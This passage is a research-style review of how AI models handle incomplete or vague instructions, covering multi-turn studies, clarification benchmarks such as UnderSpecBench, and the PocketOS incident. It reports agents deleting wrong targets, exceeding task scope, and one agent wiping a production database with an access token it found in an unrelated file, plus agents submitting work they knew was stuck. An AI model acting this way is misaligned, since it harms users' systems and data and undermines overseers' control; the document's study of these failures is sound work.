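These are only correlations, and the problems that models answer early may also be harder. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the influence of earlier replies more directly. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The change helped most with calls to software tools. It made programming results worse,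 probably because the earlier code was often worth building on.

A model may also get a different answer just by trying again, so some of those rescues could have been luck. To check this, the researchers took 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B and had the model rewrite its final answer with and without its earlier replies in the context. It scored about 36 points higher without them, so the earlier replies had clearly made its answers worse. The average benefit of removing them would be smaller, because these conversations had gone badly.

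A model can also damage a correct answer. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models, most of them older, on programs whose requirements users kept changing over eight messages. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the models broke something that had worked, and they rarely restored it in later messages.

### Restating the request

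Repeating the requirements helps, but less than one might expect. Laban and colleagues tried it with two models on four of the tasks:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces at once | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Each message repeats all the earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece at a time, then a full restatement | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last row than in the first, even though the final message contained everything the model needed in both cases. The main difference was the conversation before that message, which included the model's own wrong answers.

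That is a good reason to start a new conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend first asking the model to consolidate everything you have told it, then opening the new conversation with the result. It makes sense to check this summary before using it, because the model could include one of its own assumptions among your requirements. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) automates the idea by rewriting a scattered conversation as one explicit instruction, which improved average scores and reliability.

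Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to hold off on answering while information is missing, and then to answer as it would have if given the complete instruction. This closed much of the gap in the models tested, which suggests that they could already do the tasks but needed to learn when to answer.

### Whether newer models do better

Laban has since repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 39% was measured against giving the original instruction, whereas The Decoder describes the newer loss as measured against giving all the pieces at once. Measured that way, the older loss was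 about 36%.

Li and colleagues compared old and new models on the same tasks under the same rules. When instructions arrived a piece at a time, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's results on ordinary tests don't reliably show how well it will handle a conversation.

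*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents to answer questions. Most still did worse when the question came in pieces, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The effect has therefore shrunk but not disappeared, although none of these results cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Friction in real conversations

Unlike the simulated user, real users change their minds, lose patience and object to wrong answers. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines 249,834 conversations between people and the chat assistant Claude over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, a language model labelled the conversations and the researchers saw only totals for groups of them.

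Shao and colleagues found friction in 49.7% of the conversations. They counted anything that slowed the user's progress, including a clarifying exchange, and the friction often led to a better result. Illingworth (2026) gives the same figure in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, but overstates it by writing in the heading that half of all conversations break.

In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, or about a fifth of all conversations, a vague request and a misreading by the model made each other worse. The model alone was responsible for the friction in 38.6%, usually because it couldn't do something or made something up. The user alone was responsible in 19.4%, nearly always because the request left something out.

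Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, and specific objections tended to work best. Challenging the model's reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time, asking for something simpler 80.3%, and correcting a factual error 76.8%. Rewording the same request was less successful, but it was outright unproductive in only 19.8% of cases, so Illingworth goes too far in suggesting that rewriting a prompt doesn't help.

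These figures don't prove that challenging a model's reasoning will work for everyone, because someone who can explain what is wrong with an answer already knows a good deal about the right one. The labels are also uncertain, since the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check them. They could see a restart only if it happened within the same chat, so their results don't test the advice to open a new chat.

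### Who notices the trouble

Conversation analysts study how people talk in everyday life, including how they repair problems in conversation. In a 1977 paper on repair, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks distinguished the person who points out a problem from the person who fixes it.

Speakers usually notice and correct a problem themselves before they finish their turn, as in "Delete the login, no, the signup branch." If they don't, the listener normally raises it in the next turn, often with a question as short as "Which one?", and the speaker then supplies the correction. Most misunderstandings therefore last only a few seconds, and in this example the correction comes before anyone has deleted a branch.

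The models in Laban's experiment could also have asked a question after the first message, but on most of the tasks they usually answered straight away. On two of those tasks, they had been instructed to answer straight away. Laban and colleagues also cite a study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. When a model guesses wrong instead of asking, the user has to spot the mistake, which by then may be hard to find in a page of finished work.

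The user also has to do more to fix a misunderstanding than a listener does in ordinary conversation. A listener can say "Sorry, what?" and leave the rest to the speaker, who knows what they meant. A model that has misread a request doesn't know what the user meant, so "that's wrong" doesn't help it much. Illingworth reviewed three weeks of personal sessions with Claude and found that 71.8% of the responses to a problem flagged the mistake and left the model to fix it.

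Laban and colleagues didn't give the same pieces to people, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better. The simulated user was designed to supply the next fact without objecting to the last answer. A person might well have taken the new fact as approval of that answer, just as Suchman's photocopier users took a new instruction as a sign that their last step had worked. Someone who sees a wrong assumption in a model's reply should point it out before adding anything else. "Three hours is wrong, because some of the snowballs melt" is a clearer correction than "Two melt every 15 minutes."

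## Software bug reports with details removed: asking or guessing

In a chat, the user sees each reply and can correct a wrong assumption. Someone who gives a coding agent a bug report may see nothing until the agent has finished changing the code, so the agent has to detect that the report leaves something out. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from the code-sharing site GitHub.

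The issues came from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard benchmark in which an agent changes a program and automatic tests then check the result. People had already confirmed that each issue contained enough information. The researchers had GPT-4o reduce each issue to a short summary that described the general problem but left out what a programmer would need to fix it. One summary described an unnamed method that failed on a certain kind of input while a similar method worked.

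Agents worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** The agent got the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and couldn't ask anything.
- **Hidden:** The agent got only the summary, again with nobody to ask.
- **Interaction:** The agent got the summary and had to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user. It had the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change, and replied "I don't have that information" to anything else.

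All six models fixed more bugs when they could ask questions than in the Hidden condition, by up to 74%, but fewer than with the full issue. When it could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full issue. The equivalent figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

These percentages overstate how much the questions helped, because agents also fix some bugs from the summary alone. Suppose a model fixes 50 bugs with the full issues, 30 with the summaries, and 40 with summaries and questions. It has reached 80% of its full score, but by asking questions it has regained only half of the 20 fixes it lost without the details.

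Some agents did well without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code at length and tried several fixes. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes relied on knowledge of technical standards, and in one case it correctly guessed how a program should interpret two-digit years.

### Telling complete issues from incomplete ones

In a second experiment, each agent got either a full issue or a summary and could decide whether to ask questions. The researchers counted it as correct to ask about a summary and not to ask about a full issue, so an agent that always asked, or never did, would be right about half the time. They also varied how strongly they encouraged questions, from telling the agent to ask if anything was unclear to telling it that its success depended on having all the details.

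| Model | Right with mild encouragement | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions. With the strongest prompt, Llama asked questions on about 94% of the summaries and about 93% of the full issues, so whether it asked barely depended on whether details were missing. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly. A line such as "ask if anything is unclear" can therefore have opposite effects on different models, so it is worth testing on the model that will receive it.

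The summaries should have been easy to recognize as incomplete, because they contained fewer specifics, such as error messages and code, than real incomplete issues usually do. However, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would have counted as not asking. Agents can also fix some bugs from a summary, so not asking wasn't always a mistake.

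### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes up the user's time, and a wrong guess costs whatever it takes to put right. Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L* and a question costs *c*. Guessing then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a guess is 70% likely to be right and asking a question incurs a loss of 1. If a wrong guess incurs a loss of 10, the average loss from guessing is 3, so the agent should ask. If a wrong guess incurs a loss of 2, the average loss is only 0.6, so the agent should guess. The break-even point is a loss of about 3.3 for a wrong guess. The same rule gives the threshold of three quarters in the block-building game, where *L* was 20 and *c* was 5.

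Under this rule, even a confident agent should sometimes ask. An agent that is 95% sure a file is rubbish should still ask before deleting it if losing the file would be more than 20 times as bad as the interruption. Vague orders to delete or restart live systems, which the benchmark *UnderSpecBench* covers, could plausibly lead to losses that large.

The rule depends on several assumptions. It treats guessing and asking as the only choices, although the agent may be able to find the answer in another file without interrupting the user. It needs *L* and *c* in the same units, and it isn't obvious how many minutes of a user's attention equal one broken program. It also assumes that the user knows the answer and that the agent will get the task right after hearing it. If the answer only raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, the expected benefit of asking is (*q* − *p*)*L*. If *L* is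 10, going from 70% to 75% gives a benefit of 0.5, which is less than *c*.

Above all, the agent has to know *p*, the probability that its guess is right. Suppose a wrong guess loses 10 and asking a question loses 1. If the agent is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time, it expects to lose only 0.5 by guessing, so it doesn't ask, and it loses 3 on average. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap in the report is in effect setting *p* to 1, so it will never ask, however much is at stake.

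### What questions would recover

Unstated rules are especially easy to miss. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses. Unclear constraints cut compliance by 73 points but hardly affected completion, because most agents kept working.

Agents that asked a question got no reply, so the researchers estimated how a reply would have changed the scores. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average of three runs in which the same model and harness had complete instructions for that task. If an agent asked and then failed, but succeeded in two of the three runs with complete instructions, its score for the run would rise from 0 to two thirds. Runs without a question kept their original result.

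In the table, success means finishing the task without breaking a rule. With complete instructions, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time.

| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Success observed | Success estimated with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
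| Constraint, ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint, missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question, however narrow, gets the user to supply everything missing, and that the agent then works as if it had known all along. It also doesn't count any rules the agent broke before asking.

Even so, most constraint violations would remain. With constraints missing, estimated compliance rises only from 4.7% to 9.4%, mainly because agents asked in about one run in twenty. Asking would have been useful, because when they did ask, the matching runs with complete instructions succeeded 65% of the time. But an agent can finish the job without noticing that a prohibition is missing, whereas it soon notices a missing goal because it doesn't know what to produce.

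The researchers scored agents on rules that they had removed from the instructions. In one task, the agent had to find times for a meeting. The full instructions banned it from opening a "validation packet", and the packet's description included a warning that it exposed protected credentials. The version with missing constraints dropped the ban and the warning, and told the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". An agent that opened the packet broke the original rule by following the instructions it had, and a careful person might easily have done the same. The 0% success rate is therefore better evidence that users should state their limits than that agents are reckless.

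The harness also affected how often the same models asked. Agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. If an agent never asks, a developer may be able to fix this by changing the harness rather than the model.

### How often models ask, and what they ask about

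Chat models also tend to answer without first asking for clarification. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2026) gave four models 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Depending on the model, 58.0% to 98.8% of responses gave a substantive answer when the study's scoring required a question, a refusal or a delay. Adding an instruction to seek clarification reduced the rate for only one model, GPT-4.1-mini.

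The study first reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an unusual tendency to refuse ambiguous prompts. When Gupta ran each prompt in a separate session, this tendency turned out to be an artefact of sending the prompts one after another in the same conversation. The high rate of answering remained. But because the prompts included nonsense, the overall figures don't show how often the models should have responded with a question specifically.

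In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both how many gaps agents asked about and how many of their questions were useful. They put three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick" pit stops without being told how many seconds counted as quick. Agents could ask a simulated person questions, and it gave the stored answer if a question matched a gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

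| Model | Software: gaps asked about | Software: useful questions | Databases: gaps asked about | Databases: useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

With complete information and three attempts, the models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks and 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to ask for what was missing, they solved 1% to 9% of the software tasks and 5% to 39% of the database tasks. The drop is steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four 13% of the time.

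The researchers also chose gaps that an agent could almost never fill by guessing or searching. This put *p* close to zero, so asking was nearly always right under the cost rule. *HiL-Bench* therefore provides little evidence about whether models can tell when a guess is good enough.

The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on it. Trinh and colleagues classed some of Claude's failures as alignment failures, and in 45% of those, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. Better estimates of its own uncertainty wouldn't be enough to prevent such failures.

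Agents ask better questions when they are told to ask. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed the goal or technical details from 750 programming problems, or replaced a precise term with a vague one, and told eleven agents to ask clarifying questions before writing code. The questions in the agents' first replies covered 77% to 87% of the main points about what the user wanted, but only 54% to 66% of the missing technical details.

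The agents differed more as the conversations continued. By the end, GPT5-Coder had recovered 95.1% of the missing technical details and Claude Opus 4.1 had recovered 93.0%. GPT-5 recovered 74.8% in OpenAI's Codex and 39.6% in Aider, another coding tool, which is more evidence that the surrounding software affects how many details a model recovers.

### Training an agent to value a question

An agent might learn when to ask by seeing what its questions achieve. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that makes several copies of the situation at some point in a task. In some copies, the agent asks a particular question and then continues, while in the others it continues as it normally would. A simulated user has the same hidden wishes in every copy, so the difference between the two groups' average scores estimates how much the question helped.

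The value of a question differs from how much it reveals, a distinction the decision theorist Ronald Howard drew in 1966. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would teach the agent something about the user without helping it choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice.

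CLEAT uses the paired scores to train a small controller to predict the value of each possible question, and to train the agent to ask useful questions and act on the answers. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. The agent never has to state *p*, because training directly estimates the benefit of asking. These estimates need regular updating because a better agent may make better use of an answer or may no longer need it. When the researchers stopped updating the controller partway through training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

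With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On a travel-planning test, it scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained model and 50.5% for the best alternative. It correctly judged whether an instruction needed a question 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. Some of its leads were tiny. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, it scored 24.9% and the runner-up scored 24.2%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

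All the users in these tests were simulated, and the method needs to replay the same moment many times, which is hard to do with a real person. Unless the test penalizes questions, the controller also asks whenever it predicts any gain, however small. Anyone using the method with real people would first have to set a penalty for taking up their time.

### Asking without wearing people out

If an agent asks fifty questions during a task, answering them may take longer than doing the task, and a user who tires of answering may start approving everything. *HiL-Bench* therefore scores agents on both the share of gaps they find and the share of their questions that are useful. An agent that found 80% of the gaps by asking fifty questions, of which 8% were useful, would score 14.5 out of 100.

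Better timing can remove many of the useless questions. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it look at the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could look. Most of the gaps weren't visible in the request, so an agent that must ask all its questions before it starts would miss most of what it needs to know.

Models that explore the code first can also avoid asking the user for information that is already in the files. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking and averaged 4.0 questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and averaged 6.0, but the answers it received added only slightly more information than Claude's, by the researchers' measure. Llama averaged 2.6, and some of its questions were too general to help. For one issue, it asked about known workarounds, but the simulated user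 had none to offer.

The agent shouldn't wait too long to ask, either. A wrong guess is harder to undo once other work depends on it, and asking whether to delete a file is useless once the file is gone. In *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues recommend that harnesses let an agent ask before any action that depends on the answer. They didn't test this advice, but it follows from the cost rule.

Grouping questions can reduce interruptions. In *ClarEval*, GPT5-Coder tended to put related questions in one message and cleared up a missing detail by turn 1.5 on average. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one question and identified the next only after getting an answer, so it averaged 2.4 turns. These averages exclude details that an agent never cleared up, so an agent can look quick by asking about very little. CodeLlama averaged 1.6 turns but recovered only 38.5% of the missing details.

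People sometimes ignore long lists of questions. Simulated users don't show this problem because they read every question. In Pickering and colleagues' study, non-programmers often ignored every point when GPT-4 sent several at once. Two or three related questions per message are probably a reasonable compromise.

A user can also reduce the number of questions by saying which decisions matter, for example "Choose the file names yourself, but ask before you delete data or change how customers log in." The agent can't work out from the bug report, or from a general instruction to ask when unsure, which wrong guesses would do little harm and which would do serious harm.

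## Unclear orders to delete, restart or roll back

A coding agent that deletes a branch or restarts a live service may do damage before anybody looks, whereas a programmer can reject an agent's bad bug fix before it reaches any users. UnderSpecBench, a benchmark from July 2026, tests coding agents on actions like these deletions and restarts. The user in each task means no harm, but most versions of the order leave something unclear.

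The benchmark has 69 families of tasks from operations work, which means releasing software and keeping it running. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. Within a family, they vary the wording in three ways:

- how clearly it states the action (four levels);
- how certain it makes the target (four levels);
- whether it signals that the consequences could be broad or irreversible (two levels).

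This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts per family, or 2,208 in all. The computer system and the correct action stay the same throughout a family, so a vaguer prompt doesn't make the task itself harder.

### From a branch name to "the old one"

Suppose a project has three branches. Nobody needs login-2024 any more, login-v2 contains unmerged work, and another team uses signup-old. The correct action is to delete login-2024 and nothing else. In this invented family, the wording might get vaguer like this:

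| Level | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Delete only the branch…" | "login-2024" |
| 2 | "Remove…" | "the old login branch" |
| 3 | "Clean up…" | "the old branch" |
| 4 | "Deal with…" | "the old one" |

The clearest order is "Delete only the branch login-2024", and the vaguest is "Deal with the old one". Either could come with a warning such as "This affects everyone and can't be undone."

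To score a run, a program compares the state of the system afterwards with its state before and makes three checks. Did the agent make the intended change? Did it act on a wrong target? Did it change anything beyond the scope of the task? A run is a safe success only if the answers are yes, no and no. What the agent says it did makes no difference. For the three branches, the scoring would look like this:

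| What changed | Intended change | Wrong target | Excess scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| login-2024 is gone | Yes | No | No | Safe success |
| login-v2 is gone | No | Yes | Yes | Boundary crossed |
| login-2024 is gone, and so is the setting that protects other branches | Yes | No | Yes | Boundary crossed |
| Nothing | No | No | No | No action |

The two errors overlap heavily, because an agent that changes the wrong thing has usually also gone outside its task. In the published results, 84% to 95% of the runs with a wrong target also counted as excess scope, depending on the agent.

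### How often agents crossed a boundary

The researchers tested five combinations of harness and model. The figures below are percentages of all scored runs, except those in the fifth column, which are percentages of the runs in which the agent acted.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope | Either error | Either error, if it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
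| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |

In the benchmark, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The abstract mistakenly presents the higher range as a share of all runs, but the introduction describes it correctly. For example, Codex acted in 48.1% of all its runs and crossed a boundary in 32.6% of them, and 32.6 / 48.1 is 67.8%.

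DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked, so it had both the most safe successes and the most errors. It would probably rank first on finished jobs alone. But when 56% of actions cross a boundary and 44% are safe, acting is worthwhile on average only if the harm from a crossing is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a safe success. Deleting another team's branch surely does more harm than that. The ratio applies only to this set of prompts, most of which are deliberately vague.

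The harness influenced whether an agent asked, as it did in *AM-Bench*. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. The researchers suspect that Codex's explicit tool for asking makes it easier, but they didn't test this. Although the model asked more often in Codex, its error rate per action was also highest there.

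### Why an unclear target did the most harm

The next table compares the clearest and vaguest wording on each dimension, using only runs where the agents acted. It combines all five configurations, with DeepSeek-v4 weighted most heavily.

| Wording | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Clearest action | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
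| Vaguest action | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| No sign of serious consequences | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Sign of serious consequences | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

An agent can often work out what a vague verb means. If the order is "deal with login-2024" and the project's notes list that branch for deletion, deleting it is the only sensible response. But with "delete the old one", the agent knows the action and has to choose the target. In the logs, agents picked something plausible from the files around them and went ahead without checking.

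The models became only slightly more hesitant as the target became less clear, acting in 70.9% of runs with the clearest target and 59.5% with the vaguest. Out of every 100 runs, there were about 48 safe successes and 23 boundary crossings with the clearest target, compared with about 5 safe successes and 54 crossings with the vaguest.

No reader could reliably tell what "the old one" refers to when several things are old, so the 8.6% figure is a poor measure of how well the agents understand instructions. The agents' mistake was acting when they could have asked which one was meant.

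Signs of serious consequences barely changed how often the agents acted (65.5% without such signs, 64.0% with them). Under the cost rule for asking, an agent should demand more certainty before it guesses when a mistake would do more harm. Questions became steadily more common as the target became less clear, but with Haiku in Claude Code, a sign of serious consequences raised the share of runs with a question only from 42.0% to 47.1%. The researchers' explanation is that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question ("Which branch?"), while a warning of danger doesn't point to any missing fact. But an agent warned of danger could still sensibly ask whether the user really wants to go ahead.

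This result is weaker evidence of recklessness than it first appears, because only the wording changed and the real danger was the same with and without the warning. An agent that judged the danger by inspecting the system would have good reason to behave the same way both times.

How often agents exceeded their scope also depended on the kind of system. When the job was to change one self-contained thing, such as a branch or a release file, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, though the 77.2% comes from only three task families. One setting in these systems often controls many services, so an agent can start from the right service and still affect all the others.

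### What the benchmark leaves out

Every agent ran in fully autonomous mode, with the harness's confirmation prompts switched off, so the rates don't predict how often agents cause damage in companies where somebody approves risky commands. The tasks also ran in small simulated systems, which lack much of the information a real operator would use to work out which server somebody meant.

The researchers made the variants by substituting phrases, which isolates the effect of the wording but produces orders that a real colleague might never write. For example, people who say "the old one" have usually just been talking about it. No people did the tasks, so the benchmark can't show whether a new employee given the same terse message would have stopped to ask. The scoring also allows only one correct action per task, so it may penalise a reasonable alternative.

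One published column doesn't match its definition, which is the share of runs in which none of the three checks came out as yes. For DeepSeek-v4, the figure in that column, the safe successes and the boundary crossings add up to 121%. The other columns are consistent with each other.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

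There are two first-hand accounts. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane and Abdelwahab blame different things, but they agree on which command the agent sent and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

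| | |
|---|---|
| What the agent had to do | A routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes |
| What it inferred, by its own account | That deleting a storage volume would fix a problem with its login details, and that this would affect only staging |
| What its permissions allowed | Deleting the live volume at once, with an access token it found in an unrelated file |

Someone at PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. It also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Railway later recovered the data. Its chief executive told Good Morning America that this took 30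 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

The middle row of the table is the least certain. When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, it replied that it had guessed when it should have checked. As Futurism cautions, Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which may not describe how the agent made the decision. Crane also doesn't quote the original instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether its wording prompted the deletion.

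Later news stories report similar accidents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes Claude Opus 5 mistaking a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These stories show that newer models still cause such accidents, but not how common they are.

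### Too much inference

In both cases, the agent overreached by filling a gap with a plausible guess and treating that guess as permission. The usual complaint is the opposite, that models are too literal. A strictly literal reader couldn't carry out "delete the old one" without asking, because the words don't identify what to delete. At PocketOS, a literal reader would have reported that the login details didn't match and left the storage alone.

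One of the rules at PocketOS shows the opposite risk, that an agent will read a prohibition too narrowly. In its confession, the agent quoted an instruction never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Git is a tool that programmers use to manage branches, and it doesn't delete storage volumes, so a literal reader could have deleted the database without breaking the rule. A reader who considered the rule's purpose would have seen that it covered databases too, but the agent made that connection only afterwards. An agent therefore needs to read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. A writer can help by stating the prohibition in terms of the harm, for example "Don't delete anything that you can't restore."

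### What each remedy would have changed

Naming the exact target is the easiest fix and, judging by UnderSpecBench, the most useful change to the wording. But even with the clearest target, agents exceeded their scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, although that average includes orders with vague verbs. Naming the target wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because the order didn't involve deleting anything and so had no deletion target to name. A line such as "If the login details fail, stop and tell me" might have helped, but the agent already had a rule against guessing.

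Limiting an agent's permissions works regardless of what the agent believes. The request to delete the live volume would have failed if the token had worked only in staging. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted this way. Abdelwahab says they could be limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this option obvious.

Those limits control where a token works but don't separate permission to manage domains from permission to delete storage. The PocketOS domains probably belonged to the live service. If so, a token restricted to that environment might still have been able to delete the database. Limiting tokens by operation, as Crane requested, would close that gap. So would keeping the token out of any file that an agent working on staging could read.

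Permissions help less with an order like "delete the old one", because an agent whose job includes deleting branches needs permission to delete them and can still delete the wrong one. A team can still protect branches that contain unmerged work.

The third remedy is to require confirmation before an irreversible step, or to make the step reversible. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an email to the account's owner. The message has to make clear what is at stake. The PocketOS command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and a busy person might well have approved it. That person would be much less likely to approve "Delete the live customer database?" by accident.

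Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect immediately. The company has since applied the same delay to both. With the delay, the agent would still have made the same mistake, but Crane could have reversed it that afternoon. A delay doesn't work for restarting a live service, which interrupts its users immediately, so the agent has to get approval first.

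## A request for payment retries that leaves out the main requirement

Unlike "delete the old one", the request "Add a retry module to pay again" isn't visibly incomplete, and a programmer could start work on it straight away. Liu and colleagues explain their benchmark with an example in which a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks a coding agent for this module. The shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the reply was lost. A module that simply pays again would charge most of those customers twice.

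When a payment request times out, the shop knows only that no answer came. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* lists three possible causes: the connection failed at the start, the payment failed partway through, or it succeeded and the connection broke before the reply arrived. If 100 payments time out and 80 of them had succeeded, retrying all 100 without a safeguard against duplicates would repeat 80 charges.

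If the agent reads the request literally, it writes code that sends a new payment after every timeout. The 20 unpaid orders go through, but 80 customers pay twice. The agent has done what the user asked, because charging a customer a second time fits the words "pay again".

On an intent-based reading, the request is evidence that the user wants timed-out orders to go through. The agent checks the logs to see what a timeout usually means, finds the 80 charges, and writes a module that looks for an existing charge before sending another. The module marks 80 orders as paid and retries the other 20.

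The standard protection against this problem is an idempotency key, a unique code that the shop attaches to a payment and sends again with every retry. The payment company recognises the repeated key and returns the first result. A module that made a new key for each attempt would still charge people twice. *Idempotent requests*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, explains that a repeated key returns the first result even when that result was a server error, so retrying with the same key wouldn't complete such an order.

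### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Stated requirements are those given in the instruction, and true requirements are those the work must meet to serve the user. Liu and colleagues add inferred requirements, the agent's working estimate of the true ones. In the shop, the user stated that the module must retry payments, but the true requirements also include charging each order exactly once.

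Formally, each true requirement is a test *r* that gives 1 if the finished work *x* passes and 0 if it fails. The outcome is the product of all the tests:

*U*(*x*) = *r*₁(*x*) × *r*₂(*x*) × … × *r*ₙ(*x*)

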